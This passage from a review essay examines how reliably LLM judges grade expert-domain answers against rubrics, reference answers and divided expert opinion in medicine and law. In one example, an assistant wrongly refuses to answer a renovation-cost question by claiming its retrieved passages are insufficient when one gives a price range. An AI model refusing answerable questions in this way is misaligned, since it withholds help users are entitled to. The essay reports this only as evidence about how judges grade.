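A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still give a bad grade if the criteria are wrong. Hisada and colleagues first translated a HealthBench conversation from Brazil about acute chest pain, along with its rubric, into Japanese without adapting either. One criterion, worth 9 points, required the reply to give Brazilian emergency numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, the correct number in Japan, and scored 0.51. The same reply scored 0.84 with a rubric that physicians had adapted to Japan. None of the 54 replies from 18 models met the Brazilian criterion, while 48 met the Japanese one.

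Such faults can be hard to notice in the final results. Across the consultations where only the rubric changed, rewording a criterion reversed 17.7% of the judge's verdicts, compared with 7.3% when an unchanged criterion was regraded. Yet the ranking of the 18 models stayed largely the same, because many of the changes cancelled out.

More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control were already in the original HealthBench rubrics before they were moved to another country. One criterion deducted 8 points for good first-aid instructions. One rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication. The researchers attribute this contradiction to several physicians writing criteria that nobody had reconciled. Even a perfect judge would have reproduced the experts' disagreement in its score.

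Review by other experts can catch such mistakes. In PRBench, a second expert edited each rubric, and an independent expert then marked every criterion as valid or not, with 93.9% agreement. Review works less well for omissions, because a reviewer reading a list of sensible criteria may not think of the one that is missing. An aspirin reply could meet all three positive criteria in the invented rubric, recommend ten times the normal dose, and still score 10 out of 10, because no criterion covered dosage.

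Adding more criteria reduces that risk but can reward a long answer over a well-judged short one. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of its 2,500 Chinese medical cases exactly 30 criteria, after a pilot in which shorter lists missed essential content and longer ones drifted into minor details. Physicians then answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers, which met only 34% of the criteria. The cases were hard, since the team had removed those on which LLMs met more than half of the criteria, but the rubrics may also have asked for more than a practising doctor would consider worth writing. All 30 criteria also count equally, which the team acknowledges does not reflect how serious different errors are. The points in HealthBench and PRBench address this, provided that the experts set them well.

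### Whether agreement between experts is the right yardstick

Comparing a judge with a second expert makes sense if experts disagree mainly because they make occasional mistakes, but it can mislead if they hold different views. Suppose 70% of cardiologists would accept a certain reply about aspirin and 30% would reject it. Two cardiologists chosen at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A judge that always accepted the reply would agree with a random cardiologist 70% of the time, so it would appear better than an expert just by siding with the majority.

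Matching the level of agreement among experts also becomes easier as experts disagree more. InsightPro's judge passes with a correlation of 0.59 because the correlation between experts is 0.57. In QuArch, a judge with 89% agreement falls slightly short of the experts' agreement with each other. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases in HealthBench's meta-evaluation, so matching them is a modest achievement, whatever the reasons for their disagreement.

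A judge that agrees well with physicians can still be stricter than they are, just as the fire-safety judge was stricter than its human raters. In *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi et al., 2026), physicians and three LLM judges applied the same 1,797 criteria to Claude Opus 4.7's replies in real online consultations. Each judge agreed closely with the physicians, scoring 0.81 to 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that is more reliable than kappa when one label is rare. But the physicians' scores averaged 59.5%, while the judges' averages ranged from 49.3% to 52.7%. Most of the difference came from positive criteria, which the physicians marked as met more often. The judges also agreed more closely with each other (0.87 to 0.89) than with the physicians, so averaging their scores would not have removed the bias.

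A correlation is even less informative about strictness, because it stays the same if a judge adds a point to every score. In InsightPro's main experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave one set of ideas an average of 4.12 out of 5 for importance, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same ideas 3.24. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites a wellness benchmark on which changing the judge moved the pass rates of three of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only when the same judge has graded them all. That makes a ranking more reliable if the judge is equally strict with every model, but it doesn't show what share of the answers a physician would accept.

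## The case for keeping specialists as the graders

Supporters of specialist grading argue that LLM judges mostly lack the knowledge to check an answer's substance. The judges can grade only its presentation, such as whether it is clear, well organised and confident about its evidence. Good writing and sound content often go together, so LLM judges will still agree with experts about many answers. They will do worst on answers that are well written but wrong, which are also the most likely to mislead a patient or client. If this is right, average agreement, which PRBench and InsightPro measured, can be high even when the judge misses the errors that matter most.

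### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) carried out an early test in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They compiled 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists picked the better answer in every pair from their own field, and GPT-4 judged all the pairs. The experts and GPT-4 also compared each pair on two narrower points, such as accuracy or clarity, and explained their choices.

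GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. When the prompt told it to act as an expert in the field, those figures rose to 68% and 64%. Dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and psychologists 72%. Random choices would agree half the time, so even with the better prompt GPT-4 was only 18 points above chance in dietetics and 14 in mental health. The dietitians were 25 points above chance and the psychologists 22. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with the experts on each point.

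| Which answer is better for... | Mental health, standard prompt | Mental health, expert prompt | Dietetics, standard prompt | Dietetics, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 60% | 64% | 64% | 68% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 56% | 67% |
| Clarity | 70% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Personalisation | 67% | 67% | 56% | 44% |
| Professional standards | 64% | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| Educational context | 60% | 70% | 55% | 45% |

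In mental health, GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists more often about accuracy than about anything else, so these figures don't show that it judges style well and substance badly. But each percentage for a narrower criterion comes from only about ten comparisons, and the drop in agreement on clarity from 70% to 40% amounts to roughly three of them.

The written explanations are better evidence for keeping specialists as graders. One psychologist called an answer "harmful" because it used a couple of vague symptoms to tell the person what condition they probably had. A dietitian objected that advice for someone with diabetes did not make the dangers of the ketogenic diet clear. GPT-4's explanations often left out such problems and repeated details from the answers instead. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, but a psychologist preferred a short answer about obsessive-compulsive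 disorder because too much information might worry a reader with the condition.

Szymanski and colleagues then gave the same pairs to people with no training in either field. GPT-4 agreed with these lay raters 80% of the time in both fields, much more often than it agreed with the experts. Instructing it to act as an expert lowered its agreement with the lay raters to 76%. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train LLMs largely on lay people's preferences. Alternatively, GPT-4 and the lay raters may have overlooked the same errors. Either way, a developer who had validated this judge against ratings from the general public would have overestimated how well its grades match a dietitian's.

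### Three failing exam papers that GPT-4o passed

An LLM judge can still miss errors of substance when it has more guidance. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership must write a judgment on a set case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three LLMs for the 2025 exam. The official examiners graded the resulting judgments, and then GPT-4o graded them using the examiners' criteria and a 12-point answer key.

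| Criterion (maximum points) | GPT-4.1: examiners / GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet: examiners / GPT-4o | Bielik 2.6: examiners / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Logical flow (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
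| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50. The examiners failed all three papers, while GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. The best and worst papers were 29 points apart in the examiners' scores and 5 points apart in GPT-4o's. The examiners compared the paper by Bielik, a Polish model far smaller than the other two, to a draft outline, yet GPT-4o scored it almost level with the others. Nearly all of the gap between the examiners' scores and GPT-4o's was in legal substance. Language and style account for one point of the 51-point gap on GPT-4.1's paper, one of the 60 on Claude's and five of the 77 on Bielik's.

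A grader has to find errors and judge how much they matter, and GPT-4o's comments show failures at both. The examiners criticised GPT-4.1 for naming a panel of several adjudicators when the answer key called for a single one. GPT-4o's comments on that paper don't mention the panel and are largely about section labels, long sentences and missing explanation. On Bielik's paper, GPT-4o did note a serious error, reliance on the wrong paragraph of Article 107, but called it "a minor discrepancy" and awarded 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions. The examiners concluded that Bielik had misidentified the central legal issue, and awarded none of those points.

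This evidence comes from one case and three papers, and the examiners may have been harsher because they knew that LLMs had written the papers. They said that knowing this made no difference because the papers were so much worse than those of human candidates. A general prejudice against AI could explain some of the gap in the totals, but not why GPT-4o barely distinguished Bielik's paper from the other two. The examiners also admitted that the papers had looked legally sound at first glance. They found the faults on closer reading, so a specialist who skims might not do much better than the LLM judge.

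### Grading a question the judge cannot answer

One proposed explanation is that a judge grades badly on questions it cannot answer. Without an answer key, it has to work out the correct answer. If it gets that wrong, it is likely to accept answers that share its mistake and reject those that don't.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation directly. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full worked answers, which took about an hour per question, including checks. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six LLMs answered all 200 questions, and experts marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. Five of the six LLMs then judged the same answers, so the team could compare each judge's grading on questions it had got right with its grading on questions it had got wrong. The table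 gives Cohen's kappa for agreement between GPT-4o and the experts when GPT-4o marked single answers as correct or incorrect.

| Reference answer given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without an expert's answer, GPT-4o was not much better than chance on the questions it had got wrong. The other four judges also did worse on such questions, although for one of them the difference was small. With the expert's answer to compare against, GPT-4o's agreement on the same questions rose to 0.81 (last row), so it had lacked the correct answer. The rise doesn't fit the explanation that those questions were harder for anyone to grade. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already reported that LLMs could grade questions they had answered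 wrongly once they had a reference. The small mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues in 2023, described in the first section, also suggested this.

This problem is especially likely in benchmarks for new models, because the newest model may be more accurate than the judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method that uses a few correct labels to remove the judge's bias can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half.

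An expert doesn't have to write the reference. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, and measured how closely the five judges agreed with the experts.

| Reference answer | Cohen's kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed as correct by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
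| None | 0.46 |
| An expert's answer edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error on the top two rows overlap, so a checked LLM answer may be nearly as useful a reference as an expert's. An unchecked one is risky, because a plausible but wrong reference did far more harm than an irrelevant one. MT-Bench gave its judges reference answers written by GPT-4, and when the team reviewed the 40 for mathematics and reasoning, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Specialists could therefore check references instead of grading every answer. However, Krumdick and colleagues warn that a judge using its own answer as the reference becomes more likely to favour its own work.

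These results come from questions designed to have one correct answer, and the team left out the 14% of answers on which its experts reached no clear verdict. A reference answer can make grading worse when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had LLM judges look for errors in summaries of news articles. When a judge was shown the original article, more of the errors it reported were real, but adding a good reference summary removed 82% of that gain. With only the reference summary, the judge did no better than with neither text.

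In such cases the judge needs the evidence behind the answer. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on a benchmark of errors in text based on source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. The judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the documents and between 0.78 and 0.80 with them, where 0.5 is chance. Paying more than ten times as much for a judge did not make up for the missing documents.

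In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an LLM gave the over-cautious reply that the passages it had retrieved were not enough to answer the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it noted that one gave a price range per square foot. Similarly, a judge grading the aspirin reply might benefit more from the trial results and the guidelines than from one cardiologist's model answer.

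### Newer judges with an official answer

Supporters of LLM judges can reply that most of this evidence is out of date. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations behind current models, and the GPT-4 judge in the study of dietitians and psychologists had neither a reference answer nor an expert's rubric. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges under similar conditions and found that their scores clustered near the top of the scale, because most answers look good on their own. An official answer can also partly make up for a lack of training, as Chae and colleagues argue about the untrained raters in their fire-safety study.

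The Polish exam is harder to dismiss because GPT-4o had both the criteria and a key, but the criteria were broad. A single block of 30 points covered everything to do with legal provisions, and the key didn't assign points to individual items. A rubric line such as "applies Article 107(2), 10 points" would have specified how serious the error was. Model size may also matter. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, a study of reports on oil and gas drilling, found that small models missed errors in numbers and terminology even with structured criteria, and that larger models were more consistent judges.

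Recent tests in law are more favourable to LLM judges. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) used an LLM judge to check answers about the European Union's AI Act against correctness criteria, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled decisions. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since a judge that was wrong 5% of the time would still have about a 1 in 13 chance of making no errors in 50 decisions.

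The most informative recent test uses essays from a mock Thai bar exam. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three qualified examiners and 26 LLMs grade the same 15 answers, five for each of three questions. Every grader had the official answer and the official grading rules. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works for more than two graders. On two of the questions, alpha was 0.75 among the three examiners and also 0.75 among a panel of Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

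The panel of three LLMs was also about as strict as the examiners. Excluding three disputed answers, the LLMs gave an average of 6.1 points out of 10 and the examiners gave 5.9. On the Polish exam, by contrast, GPT-4o had given an average of 88 out of 100, while the examiners gave 25.

Eight of the 26 judges had also sat the exam, which provides another test of whether a judge must be able to answer a question to grade it. GPT-5.4 Pro earned only 2 points out of 10 on a question about the liability of business partners, yet the panel that included it graded answers to that question as consistently as the examiners did, with an alpha of 0.79 against their 0.78. Among the eight, the models that did worse in the exam were no further from the majority of examiners when judging. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that an official answer can make up for what a judge doesn't know, although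 eight models and 15 answers are a small sample.

### Decisions the official answer leaves open

The three disputed answers show that an official answer may not settle how to score a response. All three reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but didn't cite section 1023/1 of the Thai code, the exception that decides the case. Under the grading rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if the reasoning is good. The rules don't specify which applies when the decisive section is missing. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

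Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro scored the same answers between 5.5 and 7, and all nine of their written justifications mentioned the missing section. They had therefore found the legal flaw, unlike GPT-4o with the adjudicators on the Polish exam. The remaining question was how serious the flaw was. Of all 26 judges, 22 scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. None reproduced the strict examiner's marks, including the larger and more expensive models.

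This shows that replacing one LLM with another would be a poor way to discover that a strict reading exists. The judges may still have been right, since two of the three examiners agreed with them. But if the profession believed that an answer without the decisive section should fail, someone who knew that would have to write it into the rules.

Judges can also share plain errors, which limits how far a panel of them can replace an expert. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three LLM judges with a cheaper kind of automated grader. The cheaper grader made 92 errors on HealthBench, and the LLM judges gave the same wrong grade in 55.8% of their verdicts on those cases. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 27.5%. The median grade of the three LLMs never did better than the most accurate single judge, and on one dataset it did 12.8 points worse.

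Current benchmarks often rely on such panels. *GPBam* (2026), a set of exam cases in German public law, uses the median score from three LLMs by different developers, all given the reference solution. The median protects against one unusually harsh or generous judge, but not against a mistake that two judges share. The judges also grade three control answers for each case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. A judge that rewarded legal style alone would give the solution to a different case a high score, which would expose the problem. The controls don't include a well-written answer to the right case with a fatal legal error, which is closer to what the Polish examiners found, and writing one would take a specialist.

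## The case that contested questions have no single correct grade

To grade with an answer key, a rubric or examiners' marks is to assume that each answer deserves one particular grade, so if two experts differ, at least one must be wrong. Some researchers reject that assumption for contested questions and would rather report how the experts divide than decide for them. If seven in ten cardiologists would accept the aspirin reply and three would reject it, that split is itself a finding about the reply, and it is lost when a benchmark records only "correct".

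### From noise to information

The argument predates LLM judges and began in annotation, the hand-labelling of examples used to train and test software. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked people to label the relation between two terms in medical sentences. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, given to patients with severe kidney failure, to the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators labelled the link "cause" and others "side effect". Both readings are reasonable, and most experts could not tell from the sentence which was right. Nobody disagreed about a sentence that plainly called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is "not noise but signal", because it identifies the unclear sentences.

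Detailed guidelines made annotators agree more, but only by forcing choices that they might not think valid. Even medical experts agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences, and they sometimes marked a causal link because they knew it was true, even though the sentence didn't state it.

The 30% comes from labeling single sentences with a dozen overlapping options, so it is weak evidence of how often experts would agree on a grade. Aroyo and Welty also go too far when they claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". An ambiguous sentence may have no single correct label, but whether aspirin raises the risk of bleeding doesn't depend on how many cardiologists think so.

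In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) trace disagreement to the annotator (whose background and values shape the judgement), the material (which may be ambiguous) and the occasion (the same person may answer differently on another day). Only some of this disagreement is worth reporting in a benchmark. A lapse of attention is noise, and an ambiguous question can often be rewritten, but a difference in professional judgement would remain even if both problems were fixed.

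Other researchers had proposed removing disputed items from test sets or scoring only the easy ones. Basile and colleagues reply that this raises scores but hides what the task is really like. If a medical benchmark were filtered the way GPQA Diamond was, it would lose many of the questions on which patients most need careful advice.

There is some evidence that software can learn from annotators' disagreement instead. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 12*, ran a competition on datasets that kept every annotator's label, for tasks such as recognising humour or objects in pictures. Basile and colleagues report that models that took disagreement into account nearly always came closest to the full spread of labels. This is encouraging, but recognising humour is very different from grading legal advice.

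The view has since become common in research on annotation. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers from 2020 to 2025 and described the search for one true label as a "consensus trap". Its supporters find it harder to say where the view applies. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) sets out two conditions: annotators often disagree in ways that matter, and a combined label misrepresents the population's opinions even when the annotators are diverse. But *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) concedes that the boundary between tasks with and without a single truth is still poorly defined. A benchmark designer therefore needs some way to tell which questions have a single correct answer.

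### When one grader would accept two grades

A single expert may also find more than one grade reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a grading task forces such an expert to pick one. Suppose ten cardiologists decide whether the aspirin reply meets the criterion "Advises against starting daily aspirin". The table shows two invented groups.

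| | Only "met" is reasonable | Only "not met" is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Choose "met" if forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Group B | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |

The eight people in group B who would accept either grade split evenly when they have to choose, so both groups vote 6 to 4 for "met". Four people in group A would object to that grade, but nobody in group B would. An LLM judge that returned "not met" would contradict six people in group A but only two in group B. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish such groups unless the instructions tell graders what to do when both labels seem fair.

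Researchers can choose the wrong LLM judge when they measure agreement with forced choices, in which each person must pick one label. On a task about toxic online comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight LLMs by this measure, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the comparison used "response sets", in which a grader ticks every label that seems reasonable, Mistral Small ranked first and Claude matched human decisions 30% less well. In the final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 tasks and 9 LLMs, the forced-choice method picked judges that did up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets.

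The size of this effect is uncertain because the researchers had no response sets from people, so they constructed them by assuming how often someone who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They could ask the LLMs for both forced choices and response sets, and on one task that rate ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 depending on the model. If people vary as much, their forced choices are a poor standard for grading, but the study did not measure whether they do.

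The easiest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and state exactly when to use it. Alternatively, graders can select every label they find reasonable, which gives a "response set" for each item. If a team already has forced-choice grades, collecting both kinds of grade on 100 items worked almost as well in the simulations as collecting response sets for every item. Whoever uses the scores can then decide how to treat a reply that passes on one reading and fails on another. For example, a hospital might count it as a failure even if a developer would let it pass.

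### What makes physicians split

If disagreement among physicians reflects the state of medical knowledge, they should disagree most often on questions that medicine has not settled. Borgohain and Mariathas tested this on 60,896 judgements by physicians, which OpenAI had used to validate HealthBench's judge. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply checked against one criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

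Borgohain and Mariathas first used a statistical model to divide the variance in the physicians' grades among three sources. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4%, so few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% was attributed to the individual case.

That 81.8% combines disagreement between physicians with differences between replies, although Borgohain and Mariathas largely read it as disagreement. Some replies meet a criterion and others don't, and physicians often agree about which, but the model has no separate term for this. The published figures allow a rough correction. With yes-or-no grades, the variance due to disagreement is half the rate at which pairs of graders differ, or about 0.11 here, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement about the same case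 therefore makes up around 60% of the total, so more than a quarter of the 81.8% must be differences between replies on which the physicians agreed.

The splits are hard to predict. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points, and no two medical specialties differed significantly. The criterion being graded explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians split. Physicians split least on criteria about hedging (19.2% of cases) and most on criteria about asking the user for more context (30.0%).

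Uncertainty in the conversation did stand out. Physicians had separately recorded whether there was any, and of what kind, for 8,526 of the cases. The last column compares the odds of a split (cases that split divided by cases that didn't) with the odds in cases with no uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
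| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians disagree no more often on medically ambiguous questions than on clear ones. This counts against the simplest version of the view that disagreement reflects open questions in the field. It is probably because physicians who disagree about the medicine can still agree on how to grade a reply. Two cardiologists who would advise the 62-year-old differently may both accept that a good answer weighs bleeding against heart disease. Many of the 34 general criteria in this dataset concern this kind of conduct. Physicians could still disagree about a criterion that requires a particular position, such as "Advises against starting daily aspirin".

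The last row suggests that much of the disagreement could be fixed. If the cases with missing context or ambiguous wording had split as rarely as the others, the overall rate in this subset would have fallen from 19.2% to 13.3%, eliminating about three in ten splits. This is compatible with the paper's finding that the uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. That figure measures how well the labels predict whether a given case will split, and 72% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording did not. These problems may still cause a fair number of splits, even though the labels predict individual splits poorly.

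Adding the missing facts to the questions would make grading easier, but it would also remove part of what HealthBench tests, which is noticing what real patients leave out. It may be better to keep the question as it is and have the criterion specify how the reply should handle the gap, for example by asking about earlier bleeding before giving any advice.

The data cannot show how much of the remaining disagreement is worth preserving. In 94.1% of cases there were only two graders, so a split is nearly always one against one and doesn't show which opinion is more common. No physician graded the same case twice, so a considered minority view can't be distinguished from a slip. Slips could be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked twice at the same borderline breast biopsy repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

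Physicians could still belong to different schools of thought despite the low figure for physician identity, because a school that is strict on some points and lenient on others would look average overall. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to apply each criterion differently, about half of the variance previously attributed to the criterion was attributed to these differences instead. Some physicians therefore seem to have their own consistent readings of particular criteria, although the 81.8% did not change.

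### A strict reading in a Thai law exam

The Thai bar exam in the previous section is a clearer sign of real disagreement. The examiner who gave almost no credit to the three answers without the decisive section averaged 5.5 points on the other 12, not far below the other two examiners' 6.1 and 6.3. A careless or generally harsh examiner would not have produced that pattern. This examiner seems to have consistently applied one reading of a rule that the regulations leave open.

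Averaging the examiners' marks hides a minority reading. The three examiners gave one of the disputed answers 1, 7 and 8 points, for an average of 5.3. Claude 4.6 Opus gave it 5.5, close to the average but at least 1.5 points from every examiner's mark. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose the automated judge that agrees best with a human panel, so they would pass over a judge that followed the minority's reading for one that followed the majority's.

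Under German examination law, Nagl explains, an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, even if the examiner would have decided the case differently. A weakly argued solution can still earn fewer points. This rule concerns different answers to one question, whereas the Thai examiners disagreed about the value of the same answer, but both are hard to handle with a rubric that has a single path.

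Nagl gives an example in which question A is worth four points and question B six, and B arises only if the candidate answers yes to A. A candidate who defensibly answers no has no reason to discuss B. Scoring that answer out of ten penalises a legitimate position, but scoring it out of four allows full marks for less work, so someone has to decide how to make the two paths comparable. LLM judges may also struggle with unexpected paths. Nagl reports that on BenGER, a set of German case solutions, the judge disagreed with human graders most over presentation and over results reached by reasoning different from the reference solution's.

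None of this shows how whole schools of experts would grade. The Thai study had three examiners and three disputed answers, and the researchers didn't recruit the examiners for their legal philosophies. In politics, *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* treats disagreement that follows partisanship, race or gender as a genuine difference in evaluation, but those are differences in annotators' identities, not their professional training. A direct test would have consequentialists and Kantians grade the same ethics essays, or have economists who disagree about the minimum wage grade the same policy briefing.

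### What to publish instead of one label

The smallest change is to publish every expert's grade alongside the combined one. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) calls this weak perspectivism, as opposed to strong perspectivism, which also uses the disagreement in training and scoring. Publishing the individual grades requires no new data, and it lets others check whether a model fails more often on answers where the experts disagreed.

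A benchmark can go further and treat the spread of grades as the target. The LLM judge then estimates what share of experts would accept a reply, and cross-entropy measures how far the estimate is from the truth:

cross-entropy = −[p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

Here p is the actual share of experts who accept a reply, q is the judge's estimate of that share, and lower scores are better. If 70% of cardiologists accept the aspirin reply, a judge that estimates 70% scores 0.61 and one that estimates 50% scores 0.69. A judge that estimates 99% scores 1.39, the worst of the three, though it would be marked correct if it were graded only against the majority label.

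This method needs several graders per answer. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the spread of labels stabilized only at about 15 annotators per sentence. HealthBench usually has two graders, so the observed share who give a particular grade can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Another option is to accept any grade that experts consider defensible. On the disputed Thai answer, marks of 1, 7 and 8 would then all count as correct, but Claude's 5.5 would not, because it matches neither reading. The risk is that accepting too many grades makes grading meaningless. If half the experts consider "met" reasonable and the other half "not met", a judge could return either and never be wrong.

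The third approach is to score against each school separately. Basile and colleagues describe a 2020 proposal of this kind, in which a system predicts each annotator's labels and the evaluator averages its accuracy over all of them. For long answers, the equivalent would be one rubric that follows the US Preventive Services Task Force on aspirin and another that follows the American College of Cardiology. This makes sense only if the schools exist. Basile and colleagues mention a polarisation index that can help check this by comparing agreement within groups of annotators with agreement between them. Groups that agree internally but differ from each other probably hold different positions, while disagreement that is as high within the groups as between them suggests noise or an unclear question.

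### Whether such a benchmark can still rank models

The obvious objection is that people use benchmarks to choose between models, and for that they need an average grade rather than a spread of opinions. The average can be very stable even when the individual grades are not. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96.

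Rankings can also stay mostly the same when the standard changes quite a lot. Hisada and colleagues compared translated and adapted rubrics and found a Kendall's tau of 0.817 between the two rankings of 18 models, which means that 14 of the 153 pairs of models were in a different order. Someone who only wants to know which models are near the top could reasonably ignore the dispute.

But a reliable average isn't necessarily neutral. Another 17 professors from the same faculties would probably produce much the same ranking, but professors from a different legal tradition might rank the answers differently. Reporting a separate score for each school of thought shows when the choice of graders affects the result. In this invented example, two schools grade three models' answers about preventing heart disease.

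| Model | Acceptable to school 1 | Acceptable to school 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Y | 75% | 70% | 72.5% |
| Z | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |

Both schools put Z last, so a benchmark can rank Z last without favoring either school. The order of X and Y depends on how much weight each school gets. Y ranks first under equal weights, but X ranks first if school 1 gets more than 57% of the weight. A single published ranking would have hidden this choice of weights from readers.

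Benchmark designers can also take a side openly. *Perspectivist Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, a survey, distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which every annotator applies one stated belief or policy, from descriptive annotation, in which annotators use their own judgement. A hospital whose doctors follow school 1 can use a prescriptive rubric and rank X first. Designers of a benchmark for the general public have less reason to prefer either school, so they would do better to publish both columns. They would need to know each grader's school and recruit enough graders from both. HealthBench's physicians are anonymous in the published data, and most cases have two graders, who could both come from the same school.

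## Why agreement studies reach different results

Some results seem to conflict. On PRBench, an LLM judge agreed with professionals about as often as they agreed with each other, while in the study by Szymanski and colleagues, GPT-4 fell short of dietitians and psychologists. The two studies used different judges, fields and measurements. PRBench's graders judged one criterion at a time, while the dietitians chose between whole answers. Studies also differ in which statistic they use, how much their experts agree with each other, and whether they compare single answers or the average scores of whole systems. Any of these differences can make the same judge look equal to an expert or clearly worse.

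### Equal agreement without equal accuracy

Most studies compare how often an LLM judge agrees with experts to how often experts agree with each other, and treat a match as a sign that the judge is as good as an expert. An invented example shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose 400 answers each deserve either a pass or a fail, and two experts each grade 300 of them (75%) correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 225 answers and both are wrong on 25, so they agree on 250, or 62.5%. The judge grades only 260 of the same answers (65%) correctly.

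| | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts, independent errors | 225 | 25 | 62.5% |
| Judge and expert, independent errors | 195 | 35 | 57.5% |
| Judge and expert, ten more shared errors | 205 | 45 | 62.5% |

The judge gets 140 answers wrong and an expert gets 100 wrong. But if the judge and the expert share ten more errors than chance would produce, the judge agrees with the expert as often as two experts agree with each other. This overlap is plausible because a fluent but mistaken answer can mislead both a person and an LLM. Judges can also share errors with one another, so several judges in a safety benchmark may agree and all be wrong.

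Shared errors can also make an accurate judge look inaccurate. If both experts had learned the same outdated rule and misgraded the same 100 of the 400 answers, they would agree with each other on all 400, but a perfect judge would agree with them on only 300.

### One criterion or a whole answer

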